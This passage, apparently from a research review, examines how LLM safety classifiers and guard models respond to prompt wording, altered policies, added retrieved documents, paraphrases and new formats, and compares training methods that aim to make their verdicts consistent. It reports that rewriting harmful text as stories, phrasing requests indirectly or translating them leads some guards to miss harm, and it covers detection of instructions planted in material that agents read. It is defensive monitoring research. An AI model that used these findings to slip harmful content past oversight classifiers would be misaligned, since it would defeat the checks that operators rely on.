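Perhaps the instruction to ignore documents achieved so little because it only made the classifiers stricter or more lenient. Like moving a threshold, this reduces missed harm but increases false alarms, or the reverse. An instruction that helps a classifier tell harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both kinds of error.

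Kramár and colleagues found direct evidence of such a trade-off. They used three Gemini models as prompted classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared their original prompt with eight others. Some of the new prompts added instructions to correct mistakes the classifiers had made, while others were much simpler. None beat the original on both false positives and false negatives. For each model, the nine prompts' error rates lay close to a straight line, so each equal gain in detection added roughly the same number of false alarms.

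This result comes only from short inputs and from a prompt that Kramár and colleagues believe was already reasonably well optimised. A poor prompt may leave more room for real improvement.

Fomin's experiment, part of a study of how classifiers generalise to new datasets, supports that suspicion. The task was to detect instructions planted in emails and other material read by an AI agent. Llama-3.1-8B judged 10,054 inputs under each of four prompts.

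| Prompt | Planted instructions detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names the type of attack | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the type of attack more than doubled detection and cut false alarms by almost two thirds. Changing the threshold cannot improve both at once. The plain request was apparently too vague about what to detect, and a few words of description were enough to fix this.

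The security-analyst prompt had an overall false positive rate of 18.9%, but the rate was 91.1% on harmless emails from BIPIA, one of the benchmarks that also supplied the planted instructions. A model that flags nine in ten harmless emails of this kind is not distinguishing them from the bad ones, even if it catches 93% of the bad ones.

The wording of a judging prompt matters even when the definition of harm stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six LLMs' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a separate assessment of each claim in the response or a single overall assessment, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways.

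Depending on the judge's prompt, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 percentage points. Rewording a single type of prompt alone produced a spread of 20.1 points. One of the stricter wordings described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while a more lenient one used "senior AI safety evaluator".

When categories are weighted by size, copyright requests account for more than three quarters of this variation in the average harmful rate, though they made up a quarter of the test. The harmful rate for copyright varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category and none for harassment. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so many of these responses were probably close to the judge's threshold, where a slight change in strictness reverses the verdict.

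A movable threshold doesn't explain all of Zhang's results. Compared with the claim-by-claim prompts, the prompts that asked for one overall assessment judged more of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful (about 30% against 21–25%) but fewer of MiniMax M2's (under 0.5% against 2–3%). A stricter threshold would have raised both rates. The structure of the prompt must have changed which responses counted as harmful, although for MiniMax M2 the difference is only about ten responses out of 400. Zhang had no correct labels, so the study cannot show which prompts were more accurate.

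The same uncertainty affects the revised instructions in the retrieval experiment. She and colleagues rewrote the task description when they added the rules about documents. If rewording alone can move a judge's results by 20 points, some of the change in flips may come from the new wording rather than the order to ignore passages. Testing this would require a reworded instruction that does not mention documents, and measurements of false positives as well as missed harm.

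### Do classifiers follow new instructions?

A second possible explanation is that guard models rely on what they learned in training, regardless of the instruction. The best evidence comes from experiments that change the safety policy and count how many verdicts change.

Alloula and colleagues gave 13 models a policy covering five categories of harm, and then two altered versions. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of the five categories as unsafe, including requests for self-harm support resources. More than 15% of verdicts on 779 prompts in four languages should have changed, but on average only about 5% did. Leaving out the policy changed accuracy by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the models were relying on a built-in notion of safety.

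The models could understand the altered policies well enough. When Alloula and colleagues kept the same definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new policies. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to keep some of their meaning from training even when a policy defines them differently. An operator with an unusual policy could easily try changing the labels, although the models still didn't fully comply with the new policies.

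In a further test, the policy classed any mention of a ball sport as unsafe and everything else as safe. Most of the models applied it almost perfectly to prompts about sport. But two of the three specialised guard models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did poorly on harmful content that the policy allowed, probably because training had taught them to flag such content under any circumstances. Some general models also struggled. The Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% of these items wrong. General models therefore rely on their training too, though fine-tuning can strengthen that reliance.

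*LPG* (2026) describes a more precise test. The researchers took inputs that broke a rule in the operator's policy and deleted only that rule, so the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when allowed to reason. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, even though its developers trained it specifically to apply operators' policies.

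DynaGuard's verdicts do depend partly on the policy. When the researchers deleted every rule, all three models labelled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard seems to need a policy to flag anything, but its verdict often doesn't depend on the particular rule at issue. A test that only removed the whole policy would have missed this second finding.

Reasoning helped much more here than in Na's experiment or with added documents. It also raised Qwen3-4B's F1 under the full policy from 26.9% to 55.1%. Checking an input against a list of unfamiliar rules takes more steps than recognising an ordinary harmful request, and a model that answers at once may skip them. Reasoning may be worth the extra computation for operators with long or unusual policies, even if it does little for a standard one.

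Developers can also train a guard model to be easier to steer. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for policies supplied in the prompt, describes guards with a fixed list of harms as less suited to following such policies. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents guard models that receive a policy with each input. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 89.3% accuracy on 1,000 test cases, half of which broke their policy, and the 8-billion-parameter version did better than every other model in the comparison. These results show that training need not make a guard inflexible. However, most written policies prohibit much the same things, so a model can score well on such a test while relying partly on what it learned about harm in training. Retesting AdaGuard with the violated rule deleted from each policy would show how far it depends on the policy's text.

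All of this is direct evidence that classifiers follow their training over a new policy. It is weaker evidence about the instruction to ignore documents, because a changed policy requires a verdict that conflicts with the model's training, while ignoring documents requires only the verdict the model already gives when it sees the query alone. The retrieval results also show that guard models followed the instruction to some extent. Flip rates on responses fell for all three Llama Guard models. Three of the five classifiers improved on queries, and at least one of them must have been a Llama Guard model, because only two of the five were not guard models.

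### Can a model ignore text that it has read?

The third explanation is that the passages still affect the verdict even when the model correctly interprets the instruction to ignore them. The instruction doesn't remove the passages from the input, so the model still computes its verdict from every token. It also has to infer where the documents end and the request begins.

This is plausible and consistent with the flips that remained under the new instruction. Something in the longer input, whether the passages or the template around them, was still changing verdicts. But the evidence is indirect because She and colleagues observed only the classifiers' labels, not their internal activations. They therefore couldn't distinguish a model that failed to find the query from one that found it but was swayed by the passages.

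To separate these cases, researchers could mark the query unambiguously, ask the classifier to copy it out before giving a verdict, and count the flips among inputs where the copy was correct. Any remaining flips would suggest that the passages still influence the verdict. If most flips disappeared, the classifier's main problem would be finding the query, and better formatting might solve much of it.

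Of the three explanations, the threshold trade-off has direct support on short inputs, and the pull of training has direct support for changed policies. Nobody has yet tested either directly on inputs with added documents.

### Searching for a better prompt

The evidence against better instructions comes from very few prompts. She et al. wrote two new ones by hand, one for queries and one for responses. Fomin's and Zhang's results varied so much with wording that two prompts cannot show how well the best one would perform. Software can now write and compare many more prompts.

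*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) combines such a search with a statistical guarantee. The operator first chooses the largest acceptable miss rate, α. GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, then uses one set of labelled examples to write a pool of candidate prompts. The method runs the classifier with each candidate on a separate set and calculates an upper limit on that candidate's true miss rate. It discards every prompt whose limit exceeds α and, from those left, picks the one that lets through the largest share of harmless traffic. If none qualifies, it returns no prompt.

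The limit has to allow for luck, since the best of 20 mediocre prompts may look good on a small test. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails and $N$ the number of candidates. The method divides δ equally between them. For a prompt that misses none of $m$ malicious examples, the limit is

$$R_{max} = 1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{N}\right)^{1/m}$$

With α and δ both at 5%, a single prompt qualifies if it catches all the malicious examples in a set of 59. With 20 candidates, the set for each prompt has to contain 117. A prompt that misses a few examples can still qualify, but only if it is tested on a larger set.

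A fixed pool of prompts may not contain a good one, so Jawad and colleagues developed a second method, CRISP, that keeps rewriting prompts. It revises prompts that miss too many attacks so that they catch particular ones, and revises prompts that already catch enough attacks so that they block fewer harmless inputs. Each new prompt depends on earlier test results, so CRISP limits how much it learns from the test set to avoid simply tailoring prompts to those examples.

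On four datasets covering planted instructions and leaks of confidential information, the selected prompts stayed within the chosen miss rate on new test data. They also let more harmless traffic through when the operator accepted a higher miss rate. The operator can make this trade through the prompt's wording alone, which is useful because many hosted models return only a label, with no score to threshold.

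The guarantee assumes that the malicious and harmless test examples come from the same distributions as live inputs. A prompt certified on bare questions therefore has no guarantee once a search component starts adding documents. The operator could instead run the procedure on inputs that already contain retrieved passages, and the guarantee would then cover such inputs for as long as the documents stayed similar. Jawad and colleagues did not test this, but it is the most obvious next step for solving the problem through prompting. The method would at least limit missed harm, which matters more here than the number of flips.

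Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Fomin's detection rate from 11% to 46%, but also caused about two more false alarms per hundred harmless inputs. *CorrectGuard* (2026) offers some evidence that examples also help with unfamiliar data, though it studies a different task, predicting whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. Of the methods it compares, those that learn from examples in the prompt transferred most consistently to unseen datasets, and were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than trusting every verdict.

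For retrieval, the natural examples would be harmful questions surrounded by harmless passages, each with the correct label. Three examples with five passages each would add at least 15,000 characters to every call, and some classifiers could not accept inputs that long. Most queries with eight passages were already too long for Llama Guard 2.

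## Does training on reworded text make verdicts consistent?

Training changes the classifier's weights, while a new instruction does not, so training may remove a sensitivity that instructions only reduce. Rewording is a convenient shift to train on because an LLM can easily produce reworded copies of a text. In the main experiment of this kind, six guard models became much more consistent on responses they scored as unsafe, but five of the six became slightly less consistent on responses they scored as safe, which make up most live traffic.

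### How much does style matter?

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 LLM responses from a public dataset, half of them harmful, and had another LLM rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a formal news item and a story. New human labels for the rewritten responses matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so the change in style had almost no effect on whether people judged a response harmful. Four safety classifiers then judged every version.

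| Classifier | False negatives, original | False negatives, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Rewriting responses as stories made the first three classifiers more likely to call them safe, much as adding harmless retrieved documents did, and made Llama Guard slightly less likely to. The test used only 50 harmful responses, so HarmBench's rise of 24 percentage points in misses is 12 responses, and WildGuard's rise of 10 points is five. Stories also add scenery and dialogue, so part of the effect may come from diluting the harmful content. Other styles did less damage. The news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's misses but left WildGuard's unchanged, and bullet points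 made all four classifiers slightly more accurate.

Refusals are a cleaner test because they are hardly ever harmful. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) uses scores from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). It gives the example of a guard model that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" may have been enough to cause this. Llama Guard 3 8B scored an offer to change the subject at 0.96 on average, but after at least one user prompt it scored the offer 0.98 lower than a standard refusal.

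Rewording seems to matter much less when it affects only the text around the item being judged. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 classifiers that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways without changing the action, and included a placebo edit that changed only spaces. The placebo alone changed 12.7% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, which would have looked like an effect of wording without this comparison. Averaged over the six rewordings, the rate of changed verdicts was at most 1.4 points above the placebo rate for every general-purpose model, but 3.5 points above it for ShieldAgent, a specialised guard.

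Translating the request had a larger effect. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess over the placebo rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic. But a guard can be steady in this test because it doesn't use the request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. So rewording the judged text itself could still have large effects.

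### Training on sets of paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos at Qualcomm developed a way to train guard models on paraphrases without human labels. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small LLM, first answers prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hateful language. It then rewrites each answer several times, with an instruction to keep the meaning and tone. Finally, it compares the rewrites with the original answer and discards those that differ in meaning.

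Next, the guard model scores every remaining version of an answer. The researchers filter the sets partly by how much these scores vary, and then combine the scores in each set into a single target. If the set has $n$ versions with scores $p_i$, and the target is $\hat{p}$, the loss is the average distance from the target, known as an L1 loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

Training reduces this loss by moving every score in the set towards the target. It changes only a small number of weights added to the model, called LoRA adapters. It makes four passes through the data on a single GPU.

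Using one small model to write the answers, paraphrase them and check the paraphrases saves money, but an error in how the model interprets text can pass through all three steps. Pinneri and Louizos tested the model as a checker on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the chosen standard of near-equivalence. It probably does better on deliberate paraphrases, since only about a quarter of the benchmark's pairs were near-equivalent. Accepting only its most confident answers raised precision to 92% but kept just 6.5% of the near-equivalent pairs.

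One published example treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B scored them 0.21 and 0.90 before training and 0.12 and 0.44 afterwards. The second sentence is ordinary security advice, so the original guard may have been right to score it differently. Training on such a pair teaches the guard to ignore a real difference in meaning.

### Which score should the paraphrases share?

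Like the flip rate, this loss measures only consistency, so a guard could bring it to zero by giving every text the same score.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained a model to give the same yes/no answer to different phrasings of a question about an X-ray. When they trained it for consistency alone, it answered "Yes" to everything. They then added a second loss that rewarded correct answers, which requires labels. On 158 questions, this version cut the flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

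A consistency test can be misleading in the same way. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six general LLMs judge responses that gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance. The safety verdicts of one judge, Command-A, agreed 98.7% of the time across translations into five languages, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.09. High agreement is weak evidence of consistent judgment when nearly every verdict is the same. On 3,000 paraphrased responses, the judges also had very high raw agreement on safety but much lower alpha.

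For guard models, the simplest target is the mean of the scores in a set. Pinneri and Louizos found that this target often gave the fewest flips but pushed scores upwards and reduced accuracy. Some models no longer gave any text a confidently unsafe score. They therefore designed a *skew-aware* target, which depends on whether a few unusual scores lie above or below the rest.

Suppose five versions of a response receive these safety scores. We first convert each score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which spreads out values near 0 and 1.

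| Safety score | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1.39 | −1.10 | −0.85 | 0.41 | 2.20 |

The second step is to measure the skew from the quartiles, using a formula known as Bowley skewness. Here the lower quartile $Q_1$ is −1.10, the median $Q_2$ is −0.85 and the upper quartile $Q_3$ is 0.41:

$$B = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1} = \frac{0.41 - 1.10 + 1.70}{0.41 + 1.10} \approx 0.67$$

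The measure runs from −1 to 1, so 0.67 is a strong skew to the right, meaning most of the scores are low and a few are much higher. With a skew like this, the method uses the 25th percentile (0.25) as its target rather than the median (0.30) or the mean (0.45).

All three targets are below 0.5, so each would train the guard to call the response unsafe, but the mean is only just below. If the fourth score were 0.90 instead of 0.60, the mean would rise to 0.51 and train the guard to call the response safe, even though three of its five versions scored as unsafe. The other two targets would not change.

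But the median also reduced accuracy, so outliers can't be the whole problem with the mean. Another likely cause is that the procedure recalculates the target from the guard's latest scores during training, so if the scores drift upwards, the next target does too. The skew-aware rule works against this drift by choosing the 40th percentile, a little below the middle, when a set is roughly symmetric.

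For a left-skewed set, it chooses the 75th percentile. In the mirror image of the example, with scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target is 0.75, or "safe". The scores alone don't show whether this target is right. It is right if the guard scored one odd phrasing wrongly. But if the response is harmful, and 0.10 came from the one version in which the guard detected the harm, training will teach the guard to miss the harm in that version too.

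### Fewer flips on unsafe text, more on safe text

Pinneri and Louizos count a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different label. This makes their rates look high compared with those from the retrieval experiment, where each query had only one altered version. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of getting a different label, about 40% of responses would count as flipped.

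They sort responses by their original score into confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more), then average the three groups' flip rates. Training reduced this average by about 58%. They also report flip rates separately for responses that originally scored below and above 0.5, and these show a different pattern.

| Guard model | Average of three groups | Originally unsafe (below 0.5) | Originally safe (0.5 or more) |
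|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

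The flip rate fell for all six models on responses originally labelled unsafe, by about a third on average, but rose for five of them on responses originally labelled safe. The average across the three groups gives confidently safe responses only a third of the weight, though they would make up nearly all ordinary traffic.

Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B labels 1% of an operator's responses unsafe, both before and after training. At the rates in the table, training would raise the total flip rate from about 1.1% to 2.1%. It would reduce the total only if the guard labelled more than about a tenth of responses unsafe. Ordinary responses are probably easier to classify than answers to prompts about hateful language, so the actual rates would be lower. An operator who worries mainly about harmful text getting past the guard when reworded might still accept the higher total.

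Pinneri and Louizos's own comparison with temperature scaling shows another weakness of the three-group average, which can fall even when no label changes. Temperature scaling, a standard way to improve calibration, divides every log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43. That moves it from the confidently unsafe group to the ambiguous one, but the label stays the same because the score is still below 0.5. Temperature scaling cannot add or remove any flips at that threshold, yet it cut Llama Guard 3 8B's average from 44.5% to 20.3%, more than the training did. Part of the training's apparent gain may also come from scores moving between groups without changing labels.

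Scores can also move closer together without the labels agreeing. In one example, Llama Guard scored a sentence against displaying the Mexican flag in the United States at 0.21, and a version in pirate talk at 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap shrank from 0.64 to 0.12, but the two versions still received different labels.

After training, accuracy rose for five of the six models on BeaverTails, a benchmark of responses with human safety labels. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, or about 2.5% of the starting value. Llama Guard 3 8B went from 72.5% to 74.5%. A guard that had only learned to give the same answer every time would not have improved in this way. Still, both ShieldGemma models remained below 50% accuracy even as they became more consistent.

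Calibration improved for four of the six models. Expected calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.19 for the smaller Llama Guard and from 0.26 to 0.18 for the larger one, but it rose for both Granite Guardian models, from 0.05 to 0.09 and from 0.09 to 0.13. Training seems to have made both families less confident, which helped Llama Guard because it had been overconfident and hurt Granite Guardian because it had been well calibrated. The best temperature for each model supports this explanation. It fell in both families, and for Granite Guardian it ended up below 1, which indicates an underconfident model. Training followed by temperature scaling gave the best calibration for five of the six models, but temperature scaling requires labelled data.

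### Styles that were not in the training data

Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on responses rewritten in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains generalise.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.8% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
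| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.5% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The conclusion is only partly true. Flip rates fell for all six models on confidently unsafe responses and for five on ambiguous ones, but they rose for three on confidently safe responses, including both Llama Guard models. Only the ShieldGemma models and the smaller Granite Guardian improved in every group.

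The remaining flip rates are also high. Before training, ordinary paraphrases flipped 0.25% of Llama Guard 3 8B's confidently safe verdicts, while the new styles flipped 6.5%, about 26 times as many. Training on ordinary paraphrases evidently did not make the guard robust to such large changes in style. It may even have made the guard less robust by lowering the scores of safe text, so that an odd style more easily pushed them below 0.5. In one published example, a sentence discouraging women from studying computer science scored 0.94 before training and 0.44 afterwards. That change looks like an improvement, but a general fall in scores would leave harmless text closer to 0.5.

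Some of these flips may also be correct, because a melodramatic version of a rude remark can be more offensive than the original. Human labels for the restyled responses, like those that Eiras and colleagues collected, would show how many of the flips were mistakes.

### Taking the target from outside the set

Several projects in 2026 applied consistency training to LLMs themselves rather than to the classifiers around them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model given an altered prompt to behave like a copy given the clean one. The target comes from a version the model is presumed to handle well rather than from a compromise between all versions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found that this training carries over between problems that need the same correction, but can backfire when they need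 opposite ones.

The most informative follow-up for classifiers uses labels as training targets. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, with the same aim. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat messages, Qwen3Guard caught 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Karne then fine-tuned the classifier on different mixtures of data, reset the threshold each time, and tested it on new requests. The table shows recall on 105 indirect requests that the protected LLM would have answered.

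| Training data | Recall on indirect harmful requests | False positives on indirect harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

Rewording only the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but the guard began to flag one in six harmless requests that were phrased indirectly. Every indirect request in its training data had been harmful, so it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Once Karne reworded the harmless requests in the same way, the style no longer predicted the label, and most false alarms disappeared.

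A target based on the guard's own scores could not have produced this gain. Before training, Qwen3Guard classified most of the indirect requests as safe, so a set made up mostly of these requests would have had a "safe" target. The labels took little extra work because each reworded request kept the label of the original. For a developer who already has labelled data, training without labels saves little work and loses the information needed to correct a mistake the guard makes on most wordings of a request.

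The retrained guard also overreacted to violent-sounding words. It flagged 9% of harmless requests that contained one, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, compared with 0.4% before training. Karne tried to fix this by adding 1,350 harmless requests that sound harmful, taken from OR-Bench, to the training data. False alarms fell by only about one percentage point, and average recall on 24 unfamiliar benchmarks dropped from 55% to 44%, which erased the gain from training. Many of the added requests were indirect, so the guard again learned to associate indirect phrasing with one label, this time "safe".

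It worked better to write harmless requests containing violent-sounding words at all three levels of directness, and to penalise the guard for moving its scores on harmless text away from their original values. This cut false alarms on such words to 4.8% and left recall on indirect harmful requests almost unchanged at 88%, but recall on the unfamiliar benchmarks fell to 52%.

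## Does training on new formats and added context help?

The most direct way to make a guard model cope with harmless documents is to include such documents in its training data. A developer would attach retrieved passages to labelled questions, keep the labels, fine-tune the model, and measure its flip rate again on new questions with new passages. She et al. left this to future work. In related experiments, researchers trained classifiers on agent logs, conversations and noisy text, and the results give some idea of what to expect.

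Karne's work on reworded requests suggests how to set up such a test. Karne's guard came to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of a particular label. To keep a guard from treating the presence of documents the same way, the developer should attach them to both harmful and harmless questions. The training set would also need some documents that do change the correct label.

### One case in five formats

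Pham and colleagues applied this idea to formats when training the guard model UniGuard. They chose 1,000 labelled examples, some clear and some difficult, from four public safety datasets. An LLM with its refusals removed then wrote further versions of each example as a conversation, a log of one agent using tools, and a log of several agents working together.

| Format | Examples | Average tokens |
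|---|---|---|
| User prompt | 1,000 | 53 |
| Assistant response | 496 | 130 |
| Conversation | 1,000 | 275 |
| Single-agent log | 3,992 | 1,000 |
| Multi-agent log | 1,994 | 1,042 |

These versions are much looser than paraphrases. The LLM is instructed to write a new case with the same label and not to copy the original. In one published example, the counterparts of an unsafe chat response are two logs, one in which an agent chooses a malicious tool and one in which a reviewing agent ignores a privacy flag.

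The multi-agent logs include 994 safe and 1,000 unsafe logs, and the single-agent logs are just as evenly split. Pham and colleagues apparently had most cases written in both formats. The guard therefore can't predict the label from the format, which avoids the problem Karne ran into.

### The three losses

UniGuard starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. It uses learned weights to combine the final activations of all tokens into a single vector. A linear classifier then turns that vector into probabilities, so the model doesn't generate its verdict as a word. Training minimises the sum of three losses.

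The classification loss rewards correct labels. If $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the guard gives to the correct label of example $i$, then over a batch of $N$ examples

$$L_{cls} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

This treats every version of a case as a separate example. The contrastive loss links them. A small extra network converts each example's vector into another vector $z_i$ of length 1, so that the product $z_i \cdot z_j$ measures how similar two examples are. If $P(i)$ is the set of examples with the same case and label as $i$, the loss for $i$ is

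$$L_{ctr,i} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \ln \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ = 0.07. The loss is low when an example is more similar to its partners than to everything else in the batch. Each batch holds two versions of each of 16 cases, so an example has one partner and 30 others to compare with. If its similarity is 0.8 to the partner and 0.5 to all the others, the loss is about 0.35. If the partner is no more similar than the rest, the loss is 3.4.

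The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence in its verdict on one version, $c_i$, with the average probability $r_i$ that it gives to the correct label on the partners:

$$L_{cal,i} = 0.2\,\max(0,\, c_i - r_i - 0.05)^2 + 0.1\,\max(0,\, r_i - c_i - 0.05)^2$$

Suppose the guard is 95% confident about an agent log but gives the correct label a probability of only 60% when the same case is written as a conversation. The gap is 0.35, of which 0.05 is tolerated, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.018. Pham and colleagues penalize the reverse gap half as much because they consider overconfidence more dangerous than an unnecessary review.

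This loss can penalise the version that the guard gets right. Suppose the guard is 95% sure of a wrong answer on the log and 95% sure of the right answer on the conversation. The log incurs no penalty, because $c_i$ is the guard's confidence in its verdict, right or wrong. The conversation incurs a penalty of 0.2 × 0.85², or about 0.14. If $r_i$ is held fixed as a target, as Pham and colleagues suggest, the loss makes the guard less sure of its correct answer, and only the other two losses can correct its answer on the log. The total loss is $L = L_{cls} + 0.3\,L_{ctr} + L_{cal}$, with the last two terms averaged over the examples that have partners.

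### Where the 45 points come from

Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long agent logs in a layout that differs from the training logs. The task in PolicyGuardBench is to judge whether an agent's log breaks a written policy, and DynaBench applies the same task to other interactions. The table gives F1 on each benchmark, average F1 and average expected calibration error (ECE), all on a scale of 0 to 100.

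| Training | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average F1 | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Classification and calibration | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 | 48.2 | 8.4 |
| Classification and contrastive | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| All three | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 | 7.9 |

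The full method raised average F1 by 45 points, but much of that gain came from ATBench, where the original guard failed almost completely. Its F1 of 9.8 there means that it caught only about one unsafe log in 20, unless most of its few alarms were false. Larger guards did no better, with Qwen3Guard-4B scoring 8.3 and Llama Guard 3 scoring 7.3. On DynaBench, where the original guard already worked to some extent, the gain was 18 points.

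Ordinary fine-tuning on the new data, with the new output layer but without the two special losses, produced 32 of the 45 points. Adding the contrastive loss produced another 13.5. Pham and colleagues put its contribution at 20.5 points because they removed it from the full model, which left the calibration loss in place, and the calibration loss lowers F1 considerably without the contrastive loss.

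The exact form of the loss that links the versions of a case seems to matter little. One variant replaced the contrastive loss with one that pulls the predictions for all versions towards their average, much as Pinneri and Louizos did with paraphrases, but kept the classification loss and its correct labels. Its average F1 was 68.4, almost the same as the full method's.

F1 can also overrate a classifier that flags too much. On a test set that is half unsafe, labelling every item unsafe gives an F1 of 67, about what UniGuard scored on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench. GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, scored similarly on ATBench, at 66.5. Pham and colleagues do not give false positive rates, so it is hard to tell how many harmless logs an operator would have to review.

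The improvement in calibration is easier to interpret. The confidence threshold was meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases itself and send the rest to a reviewer. On the new benchmarks, UniGuard decided 73% to 78%, while the version without the calibration loss decided only 34% to 42%. The uncalibrated version was more accurate on the cases it kept, since these were the easy ones, but it would have sent reviewers far too many cases. Developers can get most of the calibration benefit without the calibration loss. Thermometer, an existing method that trains a separate model to choose the scaling temperature, reduced average ECE to about 10.

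### How new were the new formats?

Agent logs make up 71% of UniGuard's training examples, so ATBench tests whether the guard can handle a new kind of agent log, not whether it can handle agent logs after training only on chat. Removing the single-agent logs from training lowered F1 on ATBench by 4 points, and removing the multi-agent logs lowered it by 3. Removing the prompts, responses or conversations lowered it by less than half a point. Pham and colleagues did not remove both kinds of log at once, which would have shown how well a guard trained only on chat formats handles agent logs.

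Written policies were a bigger departure from the training data, which contained none. When Pham and colleagues added examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by less than half a point on the other two. Specialised guards are similarly narrow. PolicyGuard-4B, trained to detect policy violations, scored 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench but 7.1 on ATBench, although both consist of agent logs. UniGuard scored well below it on PolicyGuardBench and far above it on ATBench. Using a larger model barely helped UniGuard, whose 8-billion-parameter version averaged only half a point more than the smallest.

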